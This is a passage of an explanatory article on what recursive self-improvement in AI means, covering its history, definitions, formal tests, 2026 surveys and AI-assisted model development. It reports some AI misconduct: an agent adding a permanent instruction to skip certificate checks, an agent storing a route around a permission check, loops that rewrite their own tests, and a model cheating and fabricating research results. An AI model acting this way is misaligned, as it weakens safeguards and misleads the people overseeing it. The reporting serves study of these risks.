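# What counts as recursive self-improvement in AI: training a successor, continual learning and real-time learning

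## Where the term comes from and how it is used now

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the idea that an AI system improves AI, and that the improved system is then better at making the next improvement. The idea goes back at least to 1959, and for decades it was speculation about machines that nobody could build. By May 2026, when TechCrunch published *RSI is the new AGI*, two start-ups had named themselves after recursion and many more had put RSI in their plans. People use the term for at least three things: a model that trains its successor, a released model that keeps learning, and a model that learns in real time while it works.

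In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* covered two of these together. It described models that "learn as they go" and gave recursive self-improvement as the technical name for this. Its first example came from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who told Axios that Google was exploring whether models can continue to learn "out in the wild" after training ends. The other came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who had promised an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Hassabis was talking about a model that changes through what it encounters in use. Altman's researcher would do the work that OpenAI's staff now do, such as running experiments on new models, and it could do this without learning anything itself, so a company could succeed at either project and fail at the other.

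Axios also counted AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go in 2017, as an earlier use of the same approach. AlphaZero improved by playing against itself, but it learned only during training, before the matches that made it famous. Its engineers wrote the learning procedure, and the program never altered that procedure or did any AI research.

To judge whether RSI has begun in Hassabis's project, an observer would therefore check whether the released model has changed from one month to the next. For Altman's project, they would check how much of the laboratory's work still needs people.

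### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed

The British mathematician I. J. Good considered more than one of these possibilities early on. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed that engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, or of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a successor that was bigger and "far more economical". Good expected science to advance far faster at that stage than it ever had, and he guessed that this would happen in 1978.

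Good then noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested permitting the machine "to improve itself" instead, for example by becoming larger. Within a page, he had described both a machine that designs a different machine and a machine that changes itself, and he treated the second as a convenient substitute for the first. He also did not think the boundary between machines was very firm. If several of them communicated closely enough, he wrote, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or many.

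The usually cited version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). (Journalists often date it to 1966, but Good's own note, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, dates the final text to May 1964.) Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

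Two features of Good's argument matter in later disputes. First, the machine designs successors and does not need to change itself. Second, ultraintelligence comes before the explosion. Good did not argue that a machine short of human ability in most fields could start the process, but that is roughly what AI companies now hope for when they automate their own research. Getting from "better machines" to an "explosion" also requires an assumption about how hard each further improvement is, which economists and forecasters have since tried to express in equations.

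The present name came later, through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He started with the idea of a "seed AI". In a November 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he said he had coined that term and explained that such a system "understands its own source code" and can rewrite it. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines the term more broadly as "An AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement." Yudkowsky implied that the last two differ by listing them separately, but the glossary has no entry for recursive self-improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, credit him with the distinction most theorists now draw between a system that gets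 better at its tasks and one that expands its capacity to improve.

In other respects the 2001 text is less strict than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky wrote there of "any recursively self-improving AI, no matter how primitive", and recommended a safety feature that would save and halt such a system if its improvement suddenly accelerated. In this usage, a system can be recursively self-improving before any explosive growth in its intelligence. He also dropped Good's order of events. He asked designers who cared about safety to assume that a self-modifying system without general intelligence could begin an open-ended build-up. Ordinary futurists, he observed, thought it conservative to assume that takeoff requires near-human intelligence. The abstract of Yudkowsky (2002), *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describes recursive self-improvement as an area in which artificial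 minds might have fundamental advantages over evolved ones.

Supporters of seed AI imagined a program that reads and edits itself, and they doubted that neural networks were suited to this. *Recursive self improvement*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, lists neural networks among the architectures that "would have a harder time self-improving" because nobody designed them to do so. Yet the systems that have brought the term back into use are neural networks. Understanding what "itself" could mean for one of them requires knowing how engineers make a language model and what happens to it afterwards.

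### How a language model is made and used

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The program that carries out the operations is fairly short, and almost all of the model's abilities are stored in the weights.

Engineers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, a computer runs the model over text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token the probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

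A second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers or works through whole tasks, and a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests, scores the result. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In both stages, the data, the scores and the algorithm come from outside the model being trained. For a long time people supplied them on their own, but now they often work with an earlier model to do so.

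When the results are good enough, the developer stops training and releases the model. During the period of use that follows, called deployment, the weights are usually frozen, so conversations don't change them. The contents of the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take in at once, vary between conversations. The window holds the user's request, earlier messages, documents and the output of any tools. Models can adapt a good deal to this material. For example, a few worked examples may be enough for a model to pick up an unfamiliar notation. Researchers call this in-context learning. The adaptation is lost when the window is cleared.

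Developers can work around this loss without changing the weights. They can store notes in files and put them back into a later window. They can also run the model inside a program, called a scaffold, which feeds it input, lets it run tools and calls it again with the results. A model that uses a scaffold to pursue a task over many steps is an agent, and an agent with the right permissions can rewrite its scaffold. Zhang and colleagues sort self-improving systems by the part that changes: the prompt or context, the stored memory and skills, the weights, or the scaffolding code.

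Yudkowsky's "source code" has no single counterpart among these layers. A seed AI that edited its source code would be editing itself, but a language model that edits the code of a training program does not change its own weights. The edit affects only the next model that someone trains with that program. The distinction between improving oneself and building a successor, which Good could pass over in two sentences, is therefore now central to the subject.

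### Three criteria and four questions

The three uses of the term correspond to three criteria, each of which some people would accept as the mark of RSI:

- A model trains its successor when it does the work of developing a new model, which can then do that work better.
- A deployed model learns continually when it goes on learning after release, retains what it learns across tasks and keeps its earlier abilities.
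- A model learns in real time when what it learns takes effect within the task in which it had the experience.

The definition of real-time learning here is a working one, because writers do not yet agree on what "real time" covers. The criteria can also overlap. A model that updated its weights halfway through a task and kept the update permanently would count as doing both continual learning and real-time learning.

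These uses of the term differ in what changes, what is retained, who makes the change, and how long a round takes. Altman's automated researcher produces a new set of weights, and the new model retains whatever its training put there. The AI makes the change in place of human staff, and a round takes as long as developing a model, which today means months. In Hassabis's learner, the weights or memory of the same model change, and what it retains has to survive alongside everything it knew before. A learning rule written by engineers may make all the changes, and a round could be as short as a day. Ordinary in-context learning is faster still, but it retains nothing beyond the context window.

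None of the four addresses whether one improvement makes the next one easier, which is what the word "recursive" refers to. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) is one attempt to define it strictly. A system can meet any of the three criteria in its everyday sense and still fail a strict test of recursion.

### Divided usage in 2026

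In September 2026, leading AI companies still had no common definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, Huamani and Ortutay found that some leading companies count any feedback from AI on improving models, while others require AI to do the work fully autonomously. Anthropic had just announced that its model Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, by which it meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. This counts as RSI under the looser definition, as does much that came before it, but not under the stricter one.

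The experts the two reporters interviewed divided along the same line. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, which is a kind of RSI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described autonomous RSI as AI that designs its next version, then the version after that, and so on. He stressed that AI works much faster than people, so the process speeds up as AI takes over more of it. Thickstun and Aguirre give compatible accounts of what happens in laboratories but differ over which part deserves attention.

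Elon Musk has taken both positions. He said in March that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", but that the process was not yet fully automated. He added that it might be by the end of the year and would be by 2027 at the latest. OpenAI similarly wrote in September that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", a phrase that allows for partial RSI. Much of the public discussion relies on adjectives like "full" instead of defining the term. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that recursive self-improvement "may already be underway", but that "true" self-improving systems are close and not yet here.

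Semafor was summarising an article by Matthew Hutson in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *AI Is Starting to Build Better AI* (2026). Hutson treated RSI as a term with many meanings and asked whether parts of the process had begun, which is easier to answer than whether RSI as a whole has arrived. The article's subtitle described RSI as emerging with humans "still in the loop". That is close to a contradiction under the classic definition, which the policy researcher Helen Toner told TechCrunch leaves no need for humans.

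Other definitions are too narrow or too broad about what the system changes. Wikipedia's entry *Recursive self-improvement*, in a copy from March 2026, described early general AI systems as rewriting their own computer code. Taken literally, this excludes a model that trains a better successor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a policy project that aims to identify risk thresholds, refers to systems that can modify their own behaviour. On its own, that description is too broad, because it includes a chatbot that follows a user's correction for the rest of a conversation, which would not interest regulators.

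The term is also vague for commercial reasons. *RSI Is the New AGI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected reactions to Anthropic's account of its own productivity. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, thought the account contained some marketing along with many sincere beliefs. The analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large seed investments had gone to start-ups built around the RSI trend. Richard Socher, a founder of the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, has set a demanding standard for RSI. He told TechCrunch that he wants the entire process of having, implementing and validating research ideas to be automatic, which his company had not achieved when it launched.

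"It's a continuum, and we are all definitely making progress," Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in a podcast interview that TechCrunch quoted in May 2026. He added that RSI as people usually describe it would be a next level of acceleration, and that the industry was not quite there. The two remarks fit together awkwardly, because a next level implies a threshold and Pichai did not say where on the continuum it lies. A continuum does suit one of the four questions, who makes the change, since the share of a laboratory's research done by AI can rise from 10% to 26% to 90%. Whether a model learns from its users after release is a separate question, because a company could release such a model while people still do all its research, or fully automate its research and still release models whose weights never change.

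## Repeated improvement and recursive improvement

A system can improve for years without improving recursively. Under the strict definition, improvement is recursive only if a lasting change alters how the improver produces the next improvement. The improver is whatever produces the changes, which may be a learning rule, a program, an AI agent, a research team or a mix of these. A chess program that grows stronger under a fixed training procedure keeps its improvements, but they never change that procedure.

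In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. A reminder to run the tests for a single submission has no lasting effect. If the agent writes the reminder into its standing instructions, it changes how it does all later tasks. It could also change how it learns by changing the rule that selects examples for its next round of training, so that it sees more cases of missed tests. In the recursive version, the agent changes how it revises such selection rules. Instead of adjusting a rule directly according to the number of failures, as before, it searches over several candidate rules, and it uses that search for every later revision of its training.

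Repeated improvement may or may not be recursive. *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, has a "Teacher" configuration, in which a fixed outside agent keeps updating the target system, and a "Self" configuration, in which each accepted version of the system produces the next update. Both can produce a series of better and better versions, so the series alone is not enough to tell which configuration was used.

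### A numerical example

Suppose that three systems start with a score of 100 on some test, and that each gains 10 points in the first round.

| Improver | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| 10% better each round | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133.1 |
| Revised each round, gains shrink | 100 | 110 | 116 | 119.6 |

The fixed improver adds 10 points every time, so the score after *n* rounds is 100 + 10*n*. The improver that gets 10% better each round adds 10 points, then 11, then 12.1, so the score is 100 × 1.1ⁿ. The difference is small at first, but after 20 rounds the scores are 300 and about 673. The last improver adds 10 points, then 6, then 3.6, with each gain 60% of the one before. The score is then 100 + 25 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ), which never reaches 125.

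The improver with shrinking gains is recursive because each revision changes how the next gain comes about, but it falls behind the fixed improver in round 2 and never catches up. Whether a process is recursive therefore doesn't determine how fast it improves.

An observer cannot infer the structure from the trajectory either. A fixed rule that always adds 10% of the current score would produce the same sequence of 100, 110, 121, 133.1, just as savings grow by more each year at a constant interest rate. Conversely, an improver may be getting better while its gains shrink, because the easy improvements have run out. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends tracking performance over successive versions under a limit on total resources. This gives a fairer picture of progress than a single final score, but it does not resolve the ambiguity.

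Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) prove in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that if a system's state fully determines which improver works on it, no number of such runs can separate the effect of the improver from the effect of the state, because each state only ever appears with one improver. Comparing systems with equal scores does not solve this problem. In their example, systems A and B both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks better by 0.7 even though the two are equally good.

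The direct remedy is a swap test, in which researchers give the earlier and the later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the successors they produce. For the example in the table, they would give the original 100-point system to the improver from round 3. If the improver with shrinking gains added 15 points to that system, it would have become better at improving systems while further gains became harder to achieve. If it added 2, the revisions would have made it worse. MetaRSI, one of the systems in the audit by Chen and colleagues, went through such a test. Its developers gave one copy of a system to the original improver and another copy to the updated improver. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

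### Formal accounts

The best-known formal design for a self-revising program is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The machine has a utility function, which defines what counts as success, and a set of axioms from which it can prove statements about itself. A part of the program called the proof searcher looks for a proof that a rewrite of the machine's own software would be useful according to the utility function. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite. According to Pu and colleagues, the rewrite may also replace the proof searcher, so the machine can change how it looks for improvements.

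The guarantee is strong, but it depends on the axioms being right, and the proof is hard to find. Engineers usually try a new tool or training rule on a neural network to see whether it helps. Recent systems that take up the idea do the same. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues describe a framework inspired by the Gödel machine in which a language-model agent revises itself without predefined routines or a fixed optimisation algorithm. STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine, discussed below, run each candidate on executable tests and keep those that score well.

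Tests are a weaker safeguard than proofs, and the losses they miss can build up over rounds. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a benchmark that gives a program a limited number of steps for each task, and proves that every accepted rewrite can raise the score under the limit while the total number of tasks the program can solve falls. Suppose a program solves two tasks within the limit and five more if it runs longer. A successor that solves three within the limit and two more if it runs longer scores higher, although it solves five tasks in total instead of seven. This can happen without an adversary or a program that reasons about itself. The paper suggests retesting from time to time with a larger limit, which reveals the lost abilities.

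Generalized Agent Iteration, which Tang and colleagues presented in September 2026, is a formal framework that covers both ordinary repeated improvement and RSI. As *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, improvement counts as RSI if the improving mechanism is part of the agent, and whether the agent's goals can drift depends on whether the standard of success is grounded outside the agent.

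The two questions are independent, so they allow four combinations. In chess self-play, the mechanism and the standard are both outside the agent, because engineers wrote the training algorithm and the rules of chess determine who wins. Self-Rewarding Language Models grade their own answers during training, which brings part of the standard inside, but people still set the training recipe. A coding agent that rewrites its own improvement procedure but must pass other people's tests has the mechanism inside and the standard outside. If it can rewrite the tests too, both are inside, and a rising score may mean only that the tests have become easier. Systems of this last kind already exist. Of the 90 studies in the audit by Chen and colleagues that call their own loop RSI, 14 let the system change its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and 8 mention no fixed outside reference for those changes.

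The definition by Pu and colleagues, from October 2026, builds on Tom Mitchell's textbook account of machine learning. In that account, a program learns if its performance on a class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. Experience alone does not settle what to learn, because many policies fit the same data. A learner also needs preferences among them, which researchers call its inductive bias. Pu and colleagues include in this bias the choice of data, the training objective and the optimisation method. If *h* is the policy learned so far, *B* the bias and *E* new experience, one round of ordinary learning *A* is

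*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁)

RSI needs a further equation, in which *F* is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement:

(*B*ₜ₊₁, *U*ₜ₊₁) = *U*ₜ(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁, *F*ₜ₊₁)

*U*, the function that updates the bias, appears on both sides of the equation because it produces both the next bias and its own replacement for the next round. This prevents an endless regress in which designers add a rule for changing the learning rule, then a rule for changing that rule, and so on, always leaving a fixed rule at the top. In the coding agent example, the standing instructions belong to *h*, the rule for selecting training examples belongs to *B*, and the procedure for revising such rules is *U*.

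The equations describe structure only. Pu and colleagues add that the process must have the aim of sustained gains, but they do not require the gains to appear, so the improver with shrinking gains qualifies, and so would one that made itself worse. Luo and colleagues ask for measured results instead. Their subject is robots, where a failed grasp might lead to a correction, and a history of such corrections might teach the improver which repairs work. Let *I*₁ be an improver with this repair knowledge and *I*₀ the same improver without it. Each writes a training procedure for a new set of failures, and *J* is the result that identical learners reach with that procedure. The first requirement of Luo and colleagues is

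*J*(*I*₁) > *J*(*I*₀)

The other requirement concerns the improver's own next revision. *I*₁ is the starting point for two self-revisions, one that uses the repair knowledge and gives *I*₂, and one that has to do without it and gives *I*₂′. Recursion then requires

*J*(*I*₂) > max{*J*(*I*₁), *J*(*I*₂′)}

Beating *I*₁ rules out a revision that changes nothing. Beating *I*₂′ shows that what the improver had learned contributed to the gain and one more round of tinkering would not have been enough. Neither inequality requires the gains to grow from round to round.

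### AlphaZero, AutoML, STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaZero looks like the clearest success of machine self-improvement. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) treats its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, as the model case. The paper uses a coefficient, κ, to describe the trajectory of self-improvement. It puts κ far above zero for AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman through self-play alone, and near zero for standard language models.

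AlphaZero plays against itself, using a neural network to guide its search through possible moves, and a training algorithm then adjusts the network to the resulting games. A better network produces better games, which are better training material, so in one sense each improvement helps the next. But the method that turns games into new weights stays as the engineers wrote it. Luo and colleagues treat Expert Iteration, a method with the same pattern of search and training, as behavioural improvement plus a benefit for the next learner, neither of which amounts to recursion. One could object that the network is already part of the machinery that produces improvements, because it guides the search. The strict definition excludes AlphaZero only if better material for learning does not count as a better way of learning, and deciding whether it does is where the definition depends most on judgement.

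AutoML, short for automated machine learning, comes closer. It is software that searches for good model designs or training settings, which specialists otherwise choose by hand. In the terms of Pu and colleagues, it revises the inductive bias *B* automatically. Auto-sklearn, for example, chooses learning algorithms and their settings, but its designers specified the search procedure, and the results of the search never change it.

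Some AutoML programs also learn to search. In neural architecture search, a controller proposes network designs and learns from how accurate each one is. Luo and colleagues still do not count this as recursion, because the controller designs learners but does not revise the rules by which they collect data, judge it and learn from it. However, they stress that a system can still qualify if it has a fixed rule somewhere in the background. For example, an improver could meet their first requirement even if a fixed recipe trains it on its own history of repairs. The equations of Pu and colleagues seem stricter on this point, since they require the update function to produce its own replacement.

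STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer of Zelikman and colleagues (2024), is a short program that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code. Zelikman and colleagues then gave it its own source code to improve. It could edit that code, including its strategy for querying the model and choosing among the answers. STOP therefore has the recursive structure, but only the scaffold changes, while the language model's weights and the measure of success stay fixed. Zelikman and colleagues found that self-revision helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. They also ran a swap test, in which the original and revised improvers worked on the same tasks from the same initial solution with equal budgets. The audit by Chen and colleagues lists the result as mixed.

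The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a whole coding agent. It starts from a single agent, generates modified versions, tests them on programming tasks and stores them in an archive. It then picks agents from the archive to modify further. The agent can edit its own code, including its tools and its way of working through a task, but the underlying language model, the benchmarks and the procedure for managing the archive stay fixed. Jenny Zhang and colleagues, who built the machine, reported in 2025 that its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

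Those scores measure how well the final agent writes code. The case for calling the machine recursive is that modifying an agent is itself a coding task, as *HyperAgents* (2026) points out, so an agent that codes better may also be better at modifying itself. This is plausible, but a coding benchmark does not test it. The machine's builders did compare full runs with runs in which the improver stayed fixed. As Chen and colleagues note, this kind of comparison measures whether letting the improver change over a run helps, and the two runs generally pass through different agents. It therefore cannot establish that a later improver would do better than an earlier one if both started from the same agent.

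*HyperAgents* also criticises existing approaches for relying on fixed, handcrafted mechanisms at the upper level, which limit how fast such systems can improve. Its own system lets a "meta-agent" modify both the agent that does the tasks and the procedure for improving that agent. The system can therefore change more of its improver, but the evidence again does not include a swap test. When the researchers moved the meta-agent to new tasks, they moved the task agent with it, so the audit did not count this as a comparison from the same starting point.

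### Whether the test is too strict

Critics of the strict definition can say that it excludes almost everything and lets people overlook important loops. AlphaZero doesn't meet the definition, yet it became stronger than any human player. A company could use a fixed procedure to produce better models for years, and its competitors or a regulator would care more about the size of the gains than the structure of the loop. Chen and colleagues themselves observe that a loop with a fixed improver can produce real gains, accumulate them over rounds and repeat them in new runs, and that many useful systems work this way.

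Much of the field also uses the term more loosely. The announcement for a workshop on RSI at ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, covered loops that update weights, rewrite prompts or adapt robot controllers. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications and use the revised system for later work and improvement. This definition would include the coding agent that merely adds a reminder to its instructions, if the agent with the reminder also makes the next change.

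Defenders of the strict test can reply that it is meant to identify the property Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on, not to measure importance. That property is that each machine is a better designer than the one before. A series of better chess players built by the same unchanging method does not have it. The distinction also affects checking, because people can examine a fixed improver once but have to examine a changing one again after each revision.

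A self-improving system can pass a harmful change on to later versions. Pu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment on HyperAgents in which Roesner and Kohno included tasks with self-signed security certificates in the benchmark. The meta-agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

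The experiment also partly supports the critics, because the damage came from persistence and did not require a recursive loop. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give a similar case of a coding agent that stores a way around a permission check as a reusable skill. The skill can spread to later workflows, and to models trained on them, without any change to the agent's improver. Gong and colleagues therefore replace the single test with three categories, which still cover loops that fail the strict test. Local improvement ends with the episode, persistent adaptation carries over into later work, and recursive development changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. The system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, a borderline case, rewrites the code that organises its own work. It counts as persistent adaptation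 until someone shows that this affects later updates.

Systems with at least some recursive structure are now fairly common, so the complaint that almost nothing qualifies is also only half right. Chen and colleagues audited 90 self-described RSI studies. In 52 of them, the part that changed belonged to the system running the loop, and in 26, researchers claimed a better improver. But researchers rarely provide evidence that the recursive structure has any effect.

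### The evidence in the 2026 surveys

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, classified 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, three quarters of them from 2026. They found that nearly all the work was "bounded self-refinement", meaning improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. Typically, an automatic signal guided the loop and people audited the results afterwards. Loops that ran without human review were rare in every category. Of these, they consider the loops in which a system rewrites its own definition of success the most consequential.

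The survey's dividing line differs from the strict test's, so this finding does not mean that nearly all the work fails that test. Open-ended RSI there covers only systems that change the criteria or machinery of improvement and have no fixed outside standard. Under that definition, the recursive coding agent of Pu and colleagues would count as bounded because it works under fixed acceptance criteria. Keeping the two questions of Generalized Agent Iteration separate avoids this conflict. It also has a practical justification, since without some outside standard nobody could tell whether a system had improved.

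The audit by Chen and colleagues is more relevant to the strict test. They searched for papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and read the 114 studies that built and evaluated a working loop. Among the 90 that called their own loop RSI, 90% tested the final system in some way beyond the tasks that guided its development. Only 60% used tasks that played no part in selection, and only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the outcomes. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 ran a swap test with identical starting points and equal budgets. The later improver won in three of these tests, including MetaRSI's, and the result of the fourth, STOP's, was mixed.

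Repeated runs matter because a loop can appear to make progress by luck. Suppose every proposed change is exactly as good as the original, but the scores contain random error. A loop that accepts every new high score will still accept some changes. Counting the original's score as the first, the *i*-th score is the highest so far with probability 1/*i*, so with 99 proposals the expected number of acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2.

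That figure helps in judging the results of AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Over eight days, AIDE² considered 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-designed agent's 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. These counts are not far from what luck would produce, but the comparison is rough because the calculation assumes independent errors and ignores the size of the gains. The paper reports separate tests on other benchmarks and does not offer the rising grades as proof of general improvement. It describes its comparison of improvers as inconclusive.

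The audit also has weaknesses. An AI assistant did the first round of coding. A human also coded a random sample of the studies, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of the 177 disagreements. In that sample, the share of self-described RSI studies with properly separate test tasks fell to 45%, and the share with checked repeat runs fell to 14%, so the full count probably overstates how often studies meet these standards. The figure of 4 in 26 is more reliable, because another person independently coded all the improver comparisons. The search by phrase missed relevant work under other names, but a set of 20 established papers showed the same pattern. Eight of them claimed a better improver, and only STOP had compared an earlier improver with a later one from identical starting points.

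Robotics is further behind. Luo and colleagues found studies in which physical experience improved a robot's behaviour, helped later learning or led to a better learning procedure. Some systems also changed the improver's knowledge or tools, but no study had isolated a gain from recursion.

Showing that a system fits the second row of the numerical example, where the improver keeps getting better, would take still more evidence. Swap tests would have to cover many rounds and show growing improvements in the improver. Chen and colleagues list two studies that did part of this by trying the improvers from several successive rounds on the same starting system. Later improvers did better in both, but neither study stated that the budgets were equal.

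## A model that trains its successor

Under the first criterion, recursive self-improvement happens when one model does the work that produces the next. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on the complete version, in which every Claude could one day be built by its predecessor with no human involvement. In June 2026, Clark and Marina Favaro wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company had not reached this point.

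The second part of the criterion is that model N+1 can then do this work better. Without this requirement, the process could count as recursive even if it stopped after one step. For example, a language model could train a network that forecasts the weather better than it does, but the improvement would end there because the network cannot train other models.

AI already contributes to AI development at the leading companies. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of the software researchers already used. Which view fits better depends on what AI does at each step.

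### The work, step by step

The first step in developing the next model is to think of possible improvements and decide which ones deserve an expensive test. People still do most of this work. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement when choosing goals. In spring 2026, when the company released details of Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI.

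Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement on a smaller scale. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. But this selection favoured the models, because the researcher had chosen poorly every time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that later models have better judgement than earlier ones, but weak evidence that they have better judgement than researchers.

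The next step is writing code, which AI has taken over more than any other step. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and research systems. Engineers often give it a goal and let it choose the method. They still review the results, with help from an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website.

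Models also make training data for other models by writing practice problems and solutions or by scoring answers. They are less reliable at deciding which data a project needs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents given real research questions tested their ideas on small sets of examples they had picked by hand or generated. Expert reviewers considered this one of the worst flaws in the agents' work.

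AI is good at running experiments that someone else has specified, and Anthropic considers Claude at least as good at this as skilled people. OpenAI makes similar claims about GPT-5.6, its model family of summer 2026. In launch material quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, OpenAI wrote that its researchers used the model to diagnose failures, optimise training systems, run experiments and interpret results. It added that how much its staff use the model does not by itself measure research progress.

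The main training run comes next, and it is too expensive to repeat casually. AI helps keep it going. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours and would have taken a person two to three days.

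Help of this kind still falls well short of conducting the training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes passages from METR's November report that support this, although METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, put METR's conclusion more bluntly, saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders cannot check much of this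 because Anthropic removed from the public version of the report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The next step is evaluation, where the developer needs to trust whoever reports the results. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6, as Buntz (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. METR found more cheating in Sol, the largest model in the family, than in any public model it had tested before. Without people to catch and discard it, a fabricated result could determine how the next model is built.

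The last step is deciding which changes to keep. If one number defines success, a short program can do this by accepting every change that improves the number. The decision is harder when a new model codes better but follows instructions less reliably, because someone has to judge whether the gain outweighs the loss. Most public experiments on automated AI research avoid this problem by choosing a single score in advance.

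### Experiments with a fixed score

The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It has three files. The first prepares the data and stays fixed, the second contains the training code for a small language model, and the third contains instructions that a person writes in ordinary English (techntrek, 2026). The AI agent may edit only the training code.

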